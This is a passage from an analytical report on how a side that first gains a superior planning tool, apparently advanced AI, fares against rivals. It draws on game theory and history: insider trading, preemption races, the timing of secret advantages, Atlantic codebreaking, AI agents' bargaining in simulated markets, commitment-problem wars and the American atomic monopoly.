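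Errors can also raise the traders' profits in a single round. By Dridi and Germain's formula, ten traders who know the exact value earn 0.29 in total. If each instead has an estimate with an independent error whose variance is 3.5 times that of the value, they earn 0.37. Each trades less on a worse estimate, and together they gain more from the weaker competition than they lose from the lower accuracy. Two companies that reach the same conclusions because they use the same AI system would probably compete away more of their profit than two whose systems disagree.

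An insider may trade quickly even without a rival. Vives discusses a model in which a single trader keeps receiving new information and is impatient to use it. As trading becomes more frequent, that trader reveals the information faster and faster.

The insider can also lose some of the advantage if others can see the trades. American company insiders have to report theirs. If Kyle's insider had to do so after every round, the first report would reveal the secret information, so the insider adds random purchases and sales to hide it. In every round but the last, these account for half of the variance in the insider's orders. The insider still earns less than without the reporting rule.

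### Planning to win

Two equally powerful planners can get very different results if their owners give them different goals. *Dueling Algorithms* (Immorlica, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) examines how well the best solution to an ordinary problem does against an opponent who only wants to beat it.

Suppose a search engine has to rank ten web pages, and a user is almost equally likely to want any of them. An engine without competitors should list the pages in order of popularity, because this minimizes the average time it takes a user to find the right one. A rival can copy the list and move the top page to the bottom, which moves every other page up one place. If the user picks whichever engine ranks the wanted page higher, the rival wins about nine times in ten.

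The rival's list has the same weakness, since a third engine could move its top page to the bottom. An engine can avoid this by randomizing. If the pages are equally popular, an engine that reshuffles them for each search gets half of the users on average, whatever list its rival uses. Immorlica and colleagues show how to compute a safe mixture efficiently when the pages are not equally popular, and for several other contests. The table shows how well a rival can do against the standard solution, counting a tie as half a win.

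| Problem | What the rival can score against the standard solution |
|---|---|
| Ranking n pages | 1 − 1/n |
| Choosing the fastest route | Close to 100% |
| Hiring the better candidate | Between 51% and 82% |
| Compressing a file | Between 67% and 75% |
| Finding an item in a sorted list | 62.5% |

Routes are the extreme case because the standard solution minimizes average travel time, while a race depends only on who arrives first. Suppose one road always takes 30 minutes, and another takes 29 minutes on 99 days out of 100 and three hours on the remaining day. The first road is faster on average but loses 99% of the races. Similarly, when two competing companies have the same planner, a company that uses it to design the best product may lose customers to one that uses it to plan how to win them.

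Customers can gain from this competition. In the ranking example, a single engine puts the wanted page in position 5.5 on average. Two engines that each shuffle their lists do no better individually, but a user who checks both finds the page at position 3.85 on average in the better list. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that competition may help users, depending on how users choose between the engines, but leave the general question open. *Price of Competition and Dueling Games* (2016) takes up that question. It also cites a result by Kempe and Lucier for a different model of competing search engines, in which total welfare is at least half its maximum under certain conditions.

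### When sharing changes the total

If planning only affects how a fixed total is divided, two sides that both have planners end up about where they would have been without them, apart from what the planners cost. New Jersey's wage arbitration worked this way when both sides hired lawyers. The price of a bike in Anthropic's market would also hardly change if both agents improved.

Sharing the planner can make everyone better off when better planning finds deals that people would otherwise miss, as it did in the law library negotiations. Zero-sum results can't predict this, because finding terms that suit both sides is a different task from beating the other side. In such negotiations, a side that has the planner to itself may even gain by sharing it, if a smaller part of a larger total is worth more.

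People outside the contest can also benefit when the planner spreads, even if they never get one themselves. In Kyle's market, the noise traders lose $5,000 to one insider but only $2,875 in total to ten. Over a long day of trading, they lose almost nothing to two insiders with exactly the same information.

Sharing makes both sides worse off when equal planners lead them to spend more on the fight. The discussion in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* includes a model in which Anna and Ben each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. They can burn what they own to claim a larger share. If they burn amounts a and b, Anna ends up with

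(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b).

When both burn the same amount, a, burning slightly more gains Anna 1/(4a) per extra unit burned. She and Ben therefore both raise the amount they burn to a quarter of a galaxy. They still divide the second galaxy equally, but each ends up with 0.75 galaxies instead of the 1 they could have had by agreeing to burn almost nothing.

Greenblatt doubts that a race into space would work like this. He thinks probes travelling close to the highest possible speed would cost only a small fraction of anyone's resources, and that spending more would gain little. His opponent in the discussion answers that the money could buy more ships instead of faster ones.

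The same calculation applies to computing power, because a/(a + b) is also Anna's chance of winning the random-number game if a and b are the two sides' compute. If two rivals can buy as much compute as they like for one contest of that kind, each will spend a quarter of the prize's value, so together they will spend half of it. The waste is greater when extra compute has a larger effect on the chance of winning. The rivals would spend 65% of the prize's value in total with the exponent measured for Hex, and about 28% with the one for Connect Four.

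## Why it matters how quickly the contest is settled

Once both sides have equal planners, having had one first gives little advantage unless it has already produced a result the rival can't undo. The first holder therefore wants the resolution time, the time it takes to reach such a result, to be shorter than its lead time, the period when it alone has the planner. Decision time, the time a player has for a single move, matters for a different reason.

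More time for each decision helps the side without the planner find good moves, as slower games helped people against Leela. A longer contest also gives that side a chance to get a planner of its own. The length of a contest and the time available for each decision can differ enormously. The naval war in the Atlantic lasted more than five years, but the staff who moved convoys out of danger often had only a day or two to act.

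### A race between settlement and catch-up

Suppose Anna has a planner and Ben is trying to get one. Their contest may end at any moment, and so may her lead. The simplest assumption is that settlement arrives at a constant rate r, catch-up arrives at a constant rate c, and neither affects the other. In any short period, the chance of settlement is then proportional to r and the chance of catch-up to c, so the probability that settlement comes first is

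r / (r + c).

If Ben takes six months on average to catch up, c is 1/6 per month. If the contest takes 24 months on average to settle, r is 1/24 per month, and the chance that it ends during Anna's lead is 20%. If it takes two months on average, r is 1/2 and the chance is 75%.

Anna can still lose a contest that ends while only she has a planner. If she wins 90% of those contests and half of the ones that end later, she wins 58% of the slow contests and 80% of the quick ones.

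The answer also depends on how much the two times vary. The table keeps the same averages but holds one or both times fixed.

| | Settlement takes 24 months | Settlement takes 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Both times vary | 20% | 75% |
| Lead is exactly 6 months, settlement varies | 22% | 95% |
| Lead varies, settlement time is exact | 2% | 72% |
| Both times are exact | 0% | 100% |

In the quick contest, a fixed lead helps Anna much more than an uncertain one with the same average length. The uncertain lead has a 28% chance of ending within two months, and the chance that it lasts for years doesn't make up for this, because extra months don't help her once she has won. In the slow contest, her chances depend mostly on whether an early finish is possible. If neither side can finish in under two years, perhaps because each must first build ships or factories, she has almost no chance of winning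 during a lead that averages six months.

The basic formula depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so Ben gains as much by making the contest last twice as long as by catching up in half the time. In the two-month contest, either would reduce the chance of settlement during Anna's lead from 75% to 60%. Someone who can't build a planner quickly may still be able to prolong the contest by refusing battle, appealing a ruling or keeping negotiations going.

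In practice, how quickly the contest is settled and how quickly Ben catches up are rarely independent. Anna can push for a quick result, but what she does with the planner may show Ben how to build his own. Her lead may also discourage him. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues show that under some conditions a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can keep its rivals out of a patent race. The outcome depends on whether a firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader. If it can't, it may have no reason to keep spending, so a lead of a few days can become permanent.

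### Gains that last and gains that fade

In the hundred rounds of matching pennies, Anna's planner predicted Ben's choice nine times in ten. If Ben gets an equal planner after 25 rounds, Anna wins 60 rounds on average and has about a 98% chance of finishing ahead. If a single round, picked at random from the hundred, decided the contest, she would win only 60% of the time.

Repeated small gains are more reliable because luck averages out, and Anna keeps what she won early. But they leave her only slightly ahead, with 60 rounds to her opponent's 40. The single round would give one player everything, and its timing would matter far more than timing does in a long series.

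Gains that the rival can reverse are worth less. Suppose Anna uses her lead to win customers from Ben, and after he catches up, he wins back a tenth of those she still has every month. After 18 months, she has 15% of her original gain. If she can instead reinvest her gain so that it grows by a tenth every month, it is more than five times as large after 18 months. A sunk fleet or a competitor's bankruptcy is harder to reverse than a lower price or a temporary rise in sales.

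When the gains are temporary, the length of the contest may not matter. If the planner earns Anna an extra $1 million a month until Ben gets one, which takes him six months on average, she can expect an extra $6 million whether their rivalry lasts two years or twenty.

### Acting too early for fear of being second

So far, this report has assumed that one side already has the advantage. When both sides can still get it, the fear of coming second can make them act sooner than they would like. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) analysed this problem for two firms. The example below uses numbers from *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014), with dollars and years added as units.

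Anna and Ben each own a firm that can buy a new machine. It costs $20 million at first, and the price falls by about 21% a year. Whoever buys first earns $440,000 a year until the other buys, and after that each earns $300,000 a year. The interest rate is 10%. Each knows immediately when the other buys.

Once one firm has a machine, the other does best to wait and buy in year 13.0, when the price has fallen to $880,000. If Anna could be sure of going first, she would buy in year 11.4 for $1.3 million. Valued at the start of the game, her profit would be $611,000 and Ben's $577,000.

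Ben would rather be first, so he would buy just before year 11.4. Anna would then want to buy just before him, and so on back to year 10.1, when the machine costs $1.8 million. A firm that buys then makes $577,000, the same as it would make by going second, so neither gains by moving earlier. Their competition therefore eliminates the $34,000 advantage of going first.

Neither firm can safely wait to buy after year 10.1. *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (Steg, 2016) divides time into very short steps and works out what happens if both firms have waited past that point. With these numbers, if neither had bought by year 11.4, each would buy with a probability of about 52% in every step. They would buy together 35% of the time, which is worse for both than going second. Allowing for that risk, each would average only $577,000.

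A third competitor can delay the first purchase. Suppose three firms could buy the machine and each would earn only $150,000 a year once all three had it. No firm wants to be last, so they compete intensely to be second. The first buyer would then have the machine to itself so briefly that buying early isn't worth the higher price. Two firms buy together in year 11.0, almost a year later than the first purchase when only two firms compete, and the third waits until year 15.9. Each makes $216,000. As Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler point out, purchases that come close together don't show that the firms are copying each other.

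Fudenberg and Tirole find that two firms can avoid the race if the gain from going first is small enough. There is then an equilibrium in which both wait and adopt late. For example, a new machine might mostly take customers from the other firm, so both would do better to keep their old equipment until the machine was cheap. Each can safely wait because it would see the other buy and could respond immediately, which would not be true if the purchase were secret.

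Someone with a secure lead has no need to rush. If Anna knows that Ben can't buy before year 11.4, she can wait until then and keep the extra $34,000, but she may buy early and lose that money if she wrongly believes he is close behind. There is also no reason to race unless going first brings an advantage, and two rivals can destroy that advantage by hurrying, as the two insiders did when they traded on the same secret. In a military standoff, one side's fear of being second can spread to the other. Schelling (1958) tried to model this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*.

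### When to use a secret advantage

A hidden advantage creates the opposite temptation, to save it for something more important. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, modeled this choice for resources such as cracked codes, spies and new weapons, where using the resource usually risks revealing it. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, extended the model to secret ways of breaking into a rival's computers.

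The model uses two probabilities. Persistence, P, is the chance that the resource will still work next year if its owner doesn't use it this year. Stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner does use it. The owner knows what is at stake this year and how likely different stakes are in future years, but not when the important ones will come. The best policy is therefore to use the resource only when the stakes reach a set threshold.

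Let q be the chance that a year's stakes reach the threshold, and G the average gain when they do. A dollar next year is worth w dollars today. If V is the total value of the resource, then

V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV.

The first part covers years in which the owner uses the resource and it may survive. The second covers years in which the owner waits. Solving for V gives

V = qG / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)].

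The owner picks the threshold that maximizes V. In Axelrod and Iliev's example, a die roll sets each year's stakes at a number from 1 to 6, and w is 0.9.

| Chance of surviving a year unused | Chance of surviving a year after use | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | Use it on any roll |
| 80% | 40% | Use it on 3 or higher |
| 100% | 50% | Use it on 4 or higher |
| 100% | 0% | Use it on 5 or higher |
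| 80% | 80% | Use it on any roll |

Owners should wait longer to use an advantage if it lasts well but using it would expose it, and longer still if rare events matter far more than ordinary ones. For example, if the roll of a die sets the stakes at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, the owner of a secret that never expires but works only once should wait for a six.

An advantage that won't last long can still be worth saving if opportunities to use it come often. Suppose Ben takes six months on average to catch up with Anna. Her advantage then has only a 14% chance of lasting another year, so if she gets one opportunity a year, she should take the first one that comes, however small. If she gets an opportunity every month, the advantage has an 85% chance of lasting until the next one. If using the advantage halves that chance, she does best to wait for a roll of 3 or higher.

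Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The worm relied on four flaws unknown to the software's makers, and a fix for any of them might have weakened it, so its persistence was probably low. To make it hard to notice, its designers had it damage centrifuges with short bursts of speed while the control panel showed nothing unusual, and it escaped detection for 17 months. Low persistence, good stealth and high stakes all favoured using it early. The damage probably delayed the Iranian programme by about six months.

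They think China acted too soon in 2010, when it stopped selling rare earths to Japan during a dispute over an arrested fishing captain. China then controlled 97% of the world's exports of these metals, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan and other countries began investing in supplies from elsewhere. By the model's logic, China should have saved such a visible and long-lasting advantage for a bigger dispute.

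That judgement looks less certain now. China was still dominant enough in 2025 to disrupt foreign carmakers with new limits on rare earth exports, so using the advantage in 2010 had not destroyed it. Stealth is hard to estimate even after the event, and a government has to estimate it beforehand. An analyst who knows what happened can also easily choose probabilities that make the model fit past cases.

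A quiet period does not mean that the side without the tool is safe. Axelrod warns that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large. A rival who is saving a surprise behaves normally in minor disputes, and leaders base their expectations on those disputes.

### Codebreaking in the Atlantic

The Battle of the Atlantic is a hard test for any theory of lead time, because each side could read some of the other's messages for part of the war. Staffs learned from codebreaking where enemy ships were or where they were going, and still had to work out for themselves what to do. The campaign therefore offers evidence about timing and secrecy, but it can't show how much a side would have gained from better planning.

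Germany tried to cut Britain's supply lines with submarines called U-boats. Admiral Karl Dönitz directed them by radio into long patrol lines, and when one sighted a convoy, the others gathered to attack. The German navy scrambled its messages with Enigma, a cipher machine with rotating wheels. From mid-1941, after the Royal Navy had captured key lists and other documents at sea, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park could read the U-boats' messages regularly, and the Admiralty began to steer convoys around the patrol lines.

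U-boats sank over 300,000 tons of shipping in June 1941 and under 100,000 tons in each of the next two months. Codebreaking was one reason for the drop. The Admiralty also made more ships sail in convoy that summer, and the convoys had more escorts.

On 1 February 1942, the Atlantic U-boats switched to an Enigma machine with a fourth wheel, and Bletchley Park could no longer read their messages. The blackout lasted ten and a half months. It ended in December, thanks to documents that British sailors had taken from the sinking U-559 in the Mediterranean.

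Meanwhile, the German navy's codebreakers, the B-Dienst, had broken the cipher the Allies used for Atlantic convoys. They read much of its traffic from early 1942 until the Allies replaced it in June 1943, though often too late for Dönitz to act on it. So for most of 1942, Germany could read the Allies' most important convoy messages while the Allies could not read those of the Atlantic U-boats.

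U-boats sank more than six million tons of shipping that year, nearly three times as much as in 1941. But the blackout began just after the United States entered the war. For months U-boats found easy targets off the American coast, where ships sailed alone and there were no convoys to reroute. The number of operational U-boats also more than doubled during the year. The rise in losses therefore doesn't show how much shipping was lost because of the blackout.

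The Allies also had to avoid revealing what they knew. They restricted the decrypts to few people and generally required a plausible cover story before anyone attacked a target known only from a decrypt. In the Mediterranean, for instance, a reconnaissance aircraft might fly over an enemy convoy so that the convoy's crews would believe the aircraft had found them. Steering an Allied convoy away from U-boats was less likely to reveal the secret, because a U-boat commander who saw no ships learned very little.

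In June 1941 the Royal Navy used decrypted Enigma messages to hunt down German supply ships in the Atlantic. The Admiralty left two alone so that the losses would not look suspiciously complete, but British warships came across them by chance and caught them too. German investigators considered whether the enemy was reading Enigma, decided that it was not, and looked to other explanations, such as spies or direction finding, which locates a ship from its radio signals.

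In Axelrod's terms, rerouting had high stealth and attacking supply ships had low stealth. The Allies also had reason to use the decrypts while they could, because the Germans might change their system at any time. Using them quietly every day therefore made more sense than saving them for one great battle. Germany could lose its advantage too. Once the Allies could read the U-boats' messages again, those messages helped them discover that Germany was reading the convoy cipher.

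Neither side's codebreaking lead lasted long enough to settle a campaign that went on for years. The contest took about 44 months, counting from September 1939 to May 1943, when Dönitz withdrew his U-boats from the main convoy routes. With an average lead of ten and a half months and an average settlement time of 44 months, the simple model gives a 19% chance of settlement during the lead. One campaign can't test a probability, but in this one Germany lost 41 U-boats in May 1943 while it was still reading the convoy cipher. By then the Allies had more escorts, better radar and long-range aircraft to cover the middle of the ocean, and knowing a convoy's route could not protect a U-boat from them.

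Historians disagree about how much Allied codebreaking achieved. Jürgen Rohwer, a German naval historian, estimated that rerouting convoys saved about 300 ships in the second half of 1941. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park and later wrote the official history of British intelligence, thought Allied codebreaking as a whole shortened the war by at least two years. Clay Blair, an American historian of the U-boat war, argued that the U-boats never came close to cutting Britain off and that over 99% of the merchant ships in transatlantic convoys arrived safely. W. J. R. Gardner's *Decoding History* treats the decrypts as one cause among many.

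Part of the disagreement is about what would have happened without the decrypts. The Allies might have moved escorts and aircraft to the Atlantic sooner, weakening other campaigns. The evidence that the decrypts saved hundreds of ships is also stronger than the evidence that they decided the war.

### When the first offer wins

In some contests, a single quick decision settles the outcome before anyone can come up with a better plan. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, found signs of this in a simulated market where some AI agents shopped for customers and others represented restaurants and building contractors. A customer's agent could search for businesses, ask questions, receive offers and pay for one. When several offers came in, the customers' agents overwhelmingly took the first.

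Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* announcement gives the rates for individual models.

| Customer's model | Took the first offer | Took the second | Took the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

In the least biased result, GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors and took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues estimate that the first offer has a 10- to 30-fold advantage overall and conclude that speed can matter more than quality. The order of businesses in the search results had little effect on the leading models, so the preference was specifically for whoever replied first.

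The experiment is weaker evidence that agents turn down better offers. Bansal and colleagues don't report that the later offers were better, and if all three were equally good, the customer lost nothing by taking the first. Each percentage in the table may also come from as few as 15 purchases, since all of them are multiples of one-fifteenth.

A separate test in the same market suggests that the habit can hurt customers. When agents saw 100 search results instead of three, customers got less value from their purchases. The loss was 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led some agents to contact unsuitable businesses, whose poor offers then arrived early and were accepted. If so, a business with a superior planner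 could lose sales by spending an extra minute on a better offer.

Newer models still bargain badly for their users. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026), buyers using models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 negotiated for up to ten rounds with a seller whose opening price was above the most they could pay. They nearly always reached a deal, but at prices close to that maximum, so the seller got almost all the gain from the trade. Telling the buyers to press for the best outcome helped only a little. An opening offer can also influence agents who are free to ignore it. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that when one side of a market made the first offer, the other side's opening offers clustered around it.

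AI agents can also take too long to agree. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested them in supply-chain bargaining where every extra round reduced the value of a deal. They reached agreement at least 98% of the time, but they took about three rounds, when fully rational bargainers would have needed no more than two. They secured about 95% of the possible gains before accounting for delay, but only about two-thirds after.

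## What rivals do when they see the lead coming

A rival who knows that the other side is about to get a planner can act before it arrives. Anyone about to get one therefore has reason to ask why governments go to war instead of settling beforehand, even though they lose far more by fighting than bargainers lose by taking a round too long to agree.

Suppose Anna and Ben govern neighbouring countries, and both claim an oilfield that will yield $1 billion this year and then run dry. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and the war would cost each of them $100 million. Fighting is therefore worth $400 million to each on average, and any division that gives both of them more than that is better for both. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows that such divisions exist under very broad conditions, however unequal the two sides are, though the stronger side gets a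 larger share. To explain a war, we therefore have to show what stopped the two sides from agreeing on something better, as well as why fighting looked attractive to somebody.

Fearon finds two good answers. One is that leaders can't safely reveal some of what they know about their own strength. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and an effective plan, but explaining the plan to the Russians could have ruined it. The owner of a planner would have the same problem, because the plan itself is the best evidence of superior planning.

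The other answer is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when neither side has secrets. A side that is about to become stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later.

### A bargain that Anna can't promise to keep

Suppose now that the oilfield will last three years, and that Anna will get a planner at the end of the first. The example rests on these assumptions:

- The field yields $1 billion a year, and a dollar in the third year is worth as much as a dollar now.
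- Ben has a 50% chance of winning a war in the first year and a 10% chance after that.
- Whoever wins a war keeps all the oil from then on, and the war costs each side $100 million.
- Each year Anna proposes a division, and Ben accepts it or fights. He accepts if he is indifferent.
- Both know all of this, and nobody can enforce a promise about later years.

If Ben fights now, he averages 0.5 × 3 − 0.1, or $1.4 billion. If he waits and fights in the second year, he averages only 0.1 × 2 − 0.1, or $0.1 billion. Anna will know this, so she will offer him no more than $0.1 billion for the last two years together. Before then, she can give him at most all of the first year's oil, worth $1 billion. Waiting is therefore worth at most $1.1 billion to Ben, so he attacks now.

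The war leaves both of them worse off. Anna also averages $1.4 billion from it, while an even split of the oil would have given each of them $1.5 billion. She would happily sign such an agreement today, but Ben knows she could get more by breaking it in the second year.

The result doesn't depend on Anna making all the offers. In the second year she can expect $1.7 billion from a war, so she would never accept a deal worth less. Even if Ben made the offers, he could get only $0.3 billion for the last two years, and waiting would be worth at most $1.3 billion.

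Several changes to the example would restore peace.

| Change | Ben's average if he fights now | The most he can get by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.4 billion | $1.1 billion |
| His chance of winning falls only to 25% | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion |
| It falls to 30% in the second year and 10% in the third | $1.4 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Anna also pays him $300 million from other funds in the first year | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion |
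| A war would cost him $500 million | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |

In the third row, Ben ends up as weak as in the original example, but in two steps. Anna can give him $900 million of oil in the first year, $500 million in the second and nothing in the third. He never has a reason to fight, because each payment arrives while he is still strong enough to insist on it. A planner that improves gradually is therefore less likely to provoke an attack than one that arrives all at once.

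The side payment works only if Ben gets it before the planner arrives and Anna can't take it back. She can afford it, since she would still end up with $1.6 billion. In the last row, raising the cost of war to $200 million would change nothing, because it would make fighting now and fighting later less attractive by the same amount. To keep the peace, war would have to cost at least half a year's oil.

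Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for a dispute with no end date. Let d be the share of the prize that a war would destroy, and Δ the amount by which one side's chance of winning is about to fall. If both sides care enough about the future, that side attacks when

Δ × (1 − d) > d.

If a war would destroy a tenth of the prize, a fall of about 11 percentage points is enough to cause one. If it would destroy a fifth, the fall must exceed 25 points, and if it would destroy half, no fall is large enough.

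As Fearon points out, a declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later. Ben attacks for this reason, not because he expects Anna to invade him. In 1914 German leaders worried about Russia's growing power, and Russia could not credibly promise to show restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this made Germany much more willing to risk a war but did not cause the war by itself. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's answers to a state that is close to building AI far more capable than people, and puts more weight on the commitment problem.

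### Attacking on suspicion

In the example, Anna's planner arrives by itself, as if economic growth had produced it. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) observe that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a government can choose not to make. They show that if the rival can see that choice perfectly, there is no war.

The oilfield example illustrates why. Suppose building the planner costs Anna $450 million, and without it she and Ben would split the oil evenly for all three years. If Ben sees her start, he attacks, and she averages less than $1 billion after paying for the planner. So she doesn't start, and he has no reason to attack.

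If Ben can't see what she is doing, she may be tempted to build the planner in secret. She would keep splitting the oil evenly in the first year, because unusual generosity would give her away. In the next two years she would take nearly all of it. After paying for the planner, she would make $1.95 billion instead of $1.5 billion, and Ben would get $600 million.

Ben loses $800 million if he trusts Anna and she is building, and he gives up $100 million if he attacks and she is not. He therefore does better to attack if he thinks the chance she is building is above one in nine. As in matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both to randomize. Anna builds one time in nine and Ben attacks half the time, so eight out of nine of his attacks hit a country that was not building.

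Debs and Monteiro reach the same general conclusion, that a state may strike without conclusive evidence because it knows its rival could be hiding something. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over suspected weapons of mass destruction and found no stockpiles. Saddam Hussein had refused to readmit inspectors for almost four years, until late 2002. He had a reason to refuse even if he had no such weapons to hide, because a record of where his ordinary forces were would have been useful to his enemies.

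Uncertainty about whether a rival has the tool makes an attack more likely, but uncertainty about how well a known tool will work can make one less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that the standard models predict too many wars because they assume that states know how power will shift, when states have to estimate it. Suppose Ben knows about Anna's planner, but it has an even chance of not working at all. He can then expect a better bargain in the later years than if it were sure to work, and Anna can keep the peace by giving him $900 million of the first year's oil.

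### The American atomic monopoly

The atomic bomb is a rare case of sole possession with clear dates, although it was a weapon and so can't show how much a side gains from better planning. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, so the Americans led by just over four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, predicted in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that the country's future would be much safer if it stayed ahead, and that peace would be more likely.

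At first the Americans had hardly any nuclear bombs. The official figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). The political scientist Scott Gartner gives higher figures in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, but in both series most of the growth came in the last two years.

| Year | Bombs, according to the Department of Energy | Bombs, according to Gartner |
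|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

Even these figures overstate what the air force could have used. In April 1947 there were probably enough parts for seven bombs, and none was fully assembled. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept the bombs and would not give them to the air force's Strategic Air Command. Jacob Battle notes that the command had only 22 aircraft able to carry atomic bombs in 1947. The air force as a whole had shrunk from 243 groups in March 1945 to a low of 48, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Early Atomic Air*.

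The book chapter *The Soviet Union versus the United States* describes further problems. The bombers could not reach Soviet targets from American soil, so they needed bases abroad. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and in mid-1948 all the crews together could prepare two a day. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command late that year, he ordered a practice attack, and not one crew hit the target. Half of the 303 practice runs missed by more than 10,100 feet, almost two miles. A Hiroshima-sized bomb would not have destroyed its target from that distance.

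The Soviet Union had about 175 army divisions and could expand them to 320 within a month. In March 1949 the British estimated that Western forces could oppose them with ten divisions and a few brigades. American planners expected the Red Army to overrun continental Europe in two to six months. Under their plan, American forces would retreat to Britain and Egypt, bomb Soviet industry for a long time, and then raise an army to return to the continent.

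### Calls to strike first

The monopoly was bound to end, so the United States was in Ben's position, as the side whose advantage would shrink. Some people concluded, as the theory suggests, that it should use its advantage before losing it. In January 1946 Groves wrote that a realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. John von Neumann, who had proved the minimax theorem, reportedly favoured attacking at once.

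The historian Gian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war was widespread among American military leaders after 1945 and influenced their planning. They often spoke of it guardedly, because Americans liked to think their country never struck first. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950, calling it a weapon of dictators.

An ultimatum of the kind Russell wanted would have faced the commitment problem from the other side, because it would have required Soviet leaders to give up the one project that could restore the balance in return for American restraint that nobody could enforce. They would have had reason to refuse unless they were sure the United States would fight, and a war would probably have begun with the loss of Western Europe.

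### The Berlin blockade

In 1948 the Soviet Union challenged the Americans while they still had a monopoly on atomic weapons. Berlin lay deep inside the Soviet zone of occupied Germany, but American, British and French troops held its western half. On 24 June, Soviet forces cut the road, rail and river routes from the west. The Western powers supplied the city by air, and the Air Force History Support Office's *To Save a City* puts the total at 2.3 million tons over fifteen months. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

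If Stalin had waited another year or so, he would have had a bomb of his own, but waiting would not have stopped a different shift in power. The Western powers were about to turn their zones into a West German state tied to Western Europe, and Soviet leaders thought this would leave them permanently worse off. They acted while they could still hope to prevent it, as Ben does when he sees the planner coming.

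The Soviets also acted carefully. They tried minor harassment before the full blockade, and during it they did not try to stop the airlift by jamming its radar or shooting at its aircraft. Soviet officers kept working with Western officers at the centre that managed the air routes, and food and coal continued to reach West Berlin from the Soviet zone. When the airlift succeeded, Stalin accepted a political defeat even though his army was far stronger on the ground, and the creation of a West German state went ahead.

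*The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes part of this caution to the atomic bomb. Soviet leaders privately feared an atomic attack if war came, and they had already backed away from confrontations over Iran, Turkey and Japan. But there is little direct evidence that they considered the bomb in their decisions about Berlin, and the Soviet Union, which had just lost more than 20 million people, had other reasons to avoid a war.

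The Soviet Union responded to the American atomic bomb by trying to catch up. As soon as the Second World War ended, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet one. After the test in August 1949, he remarked that if the Soviet bomb had come a year or eighteen months later, the Americans might have "tested" theirs on the Soviet Union.

### Why the monopoly won so little

The American atomic monopoly probably made Soviet leaders more cautious, but it did not make them leave Eastern Europe, prevent the Berlin blockade or stop their bomb programme. The shortage of American bombs explains this well for the first two or three years, but less well for 1949, when the United States had more than a hundred. Even then, the historian David Holloway reports, a committee set up by the American military chiefs concluded that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

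That finding points to Soviet conventional strength, which I would expect to matter more than the number of bombs

 alone. The Red Army could not reach the United States, but it could take Western Europe, and bombers could not stop it from doing so. The contest would therefore have taken years to settle, and the Americans had enough bombs to begin it for only the last year or so of their lead.

It is harder to tell how much moral and political restraint mattered. Truman kept the bombs out of military hands and said he prayed that he would never have to use them again, though in September 1948 he approved a policy of being ready to use them. No president had to choose between restraint and a quick, easy victory, because no such victory was ever available. Restraint may also help explain why there were so few bombs, since the country chose to demobilize and did not treat building bombs as an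 emergency. Technical trouble with the plutonium reactors also slowed production.

Some American leaders also misjudged their lead time. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years to build a bomb, and in 1948 American intelligence considered mid-1953 the most likely date. The scientific administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had been much closer in 1944, when they warned that another country could catch up in three or four years. Anyone who accepted Groves's estimate had little reason to hurry. With a better estimate, the United States might have built more bombs sooner, but the Red Army would have stayed where it was.

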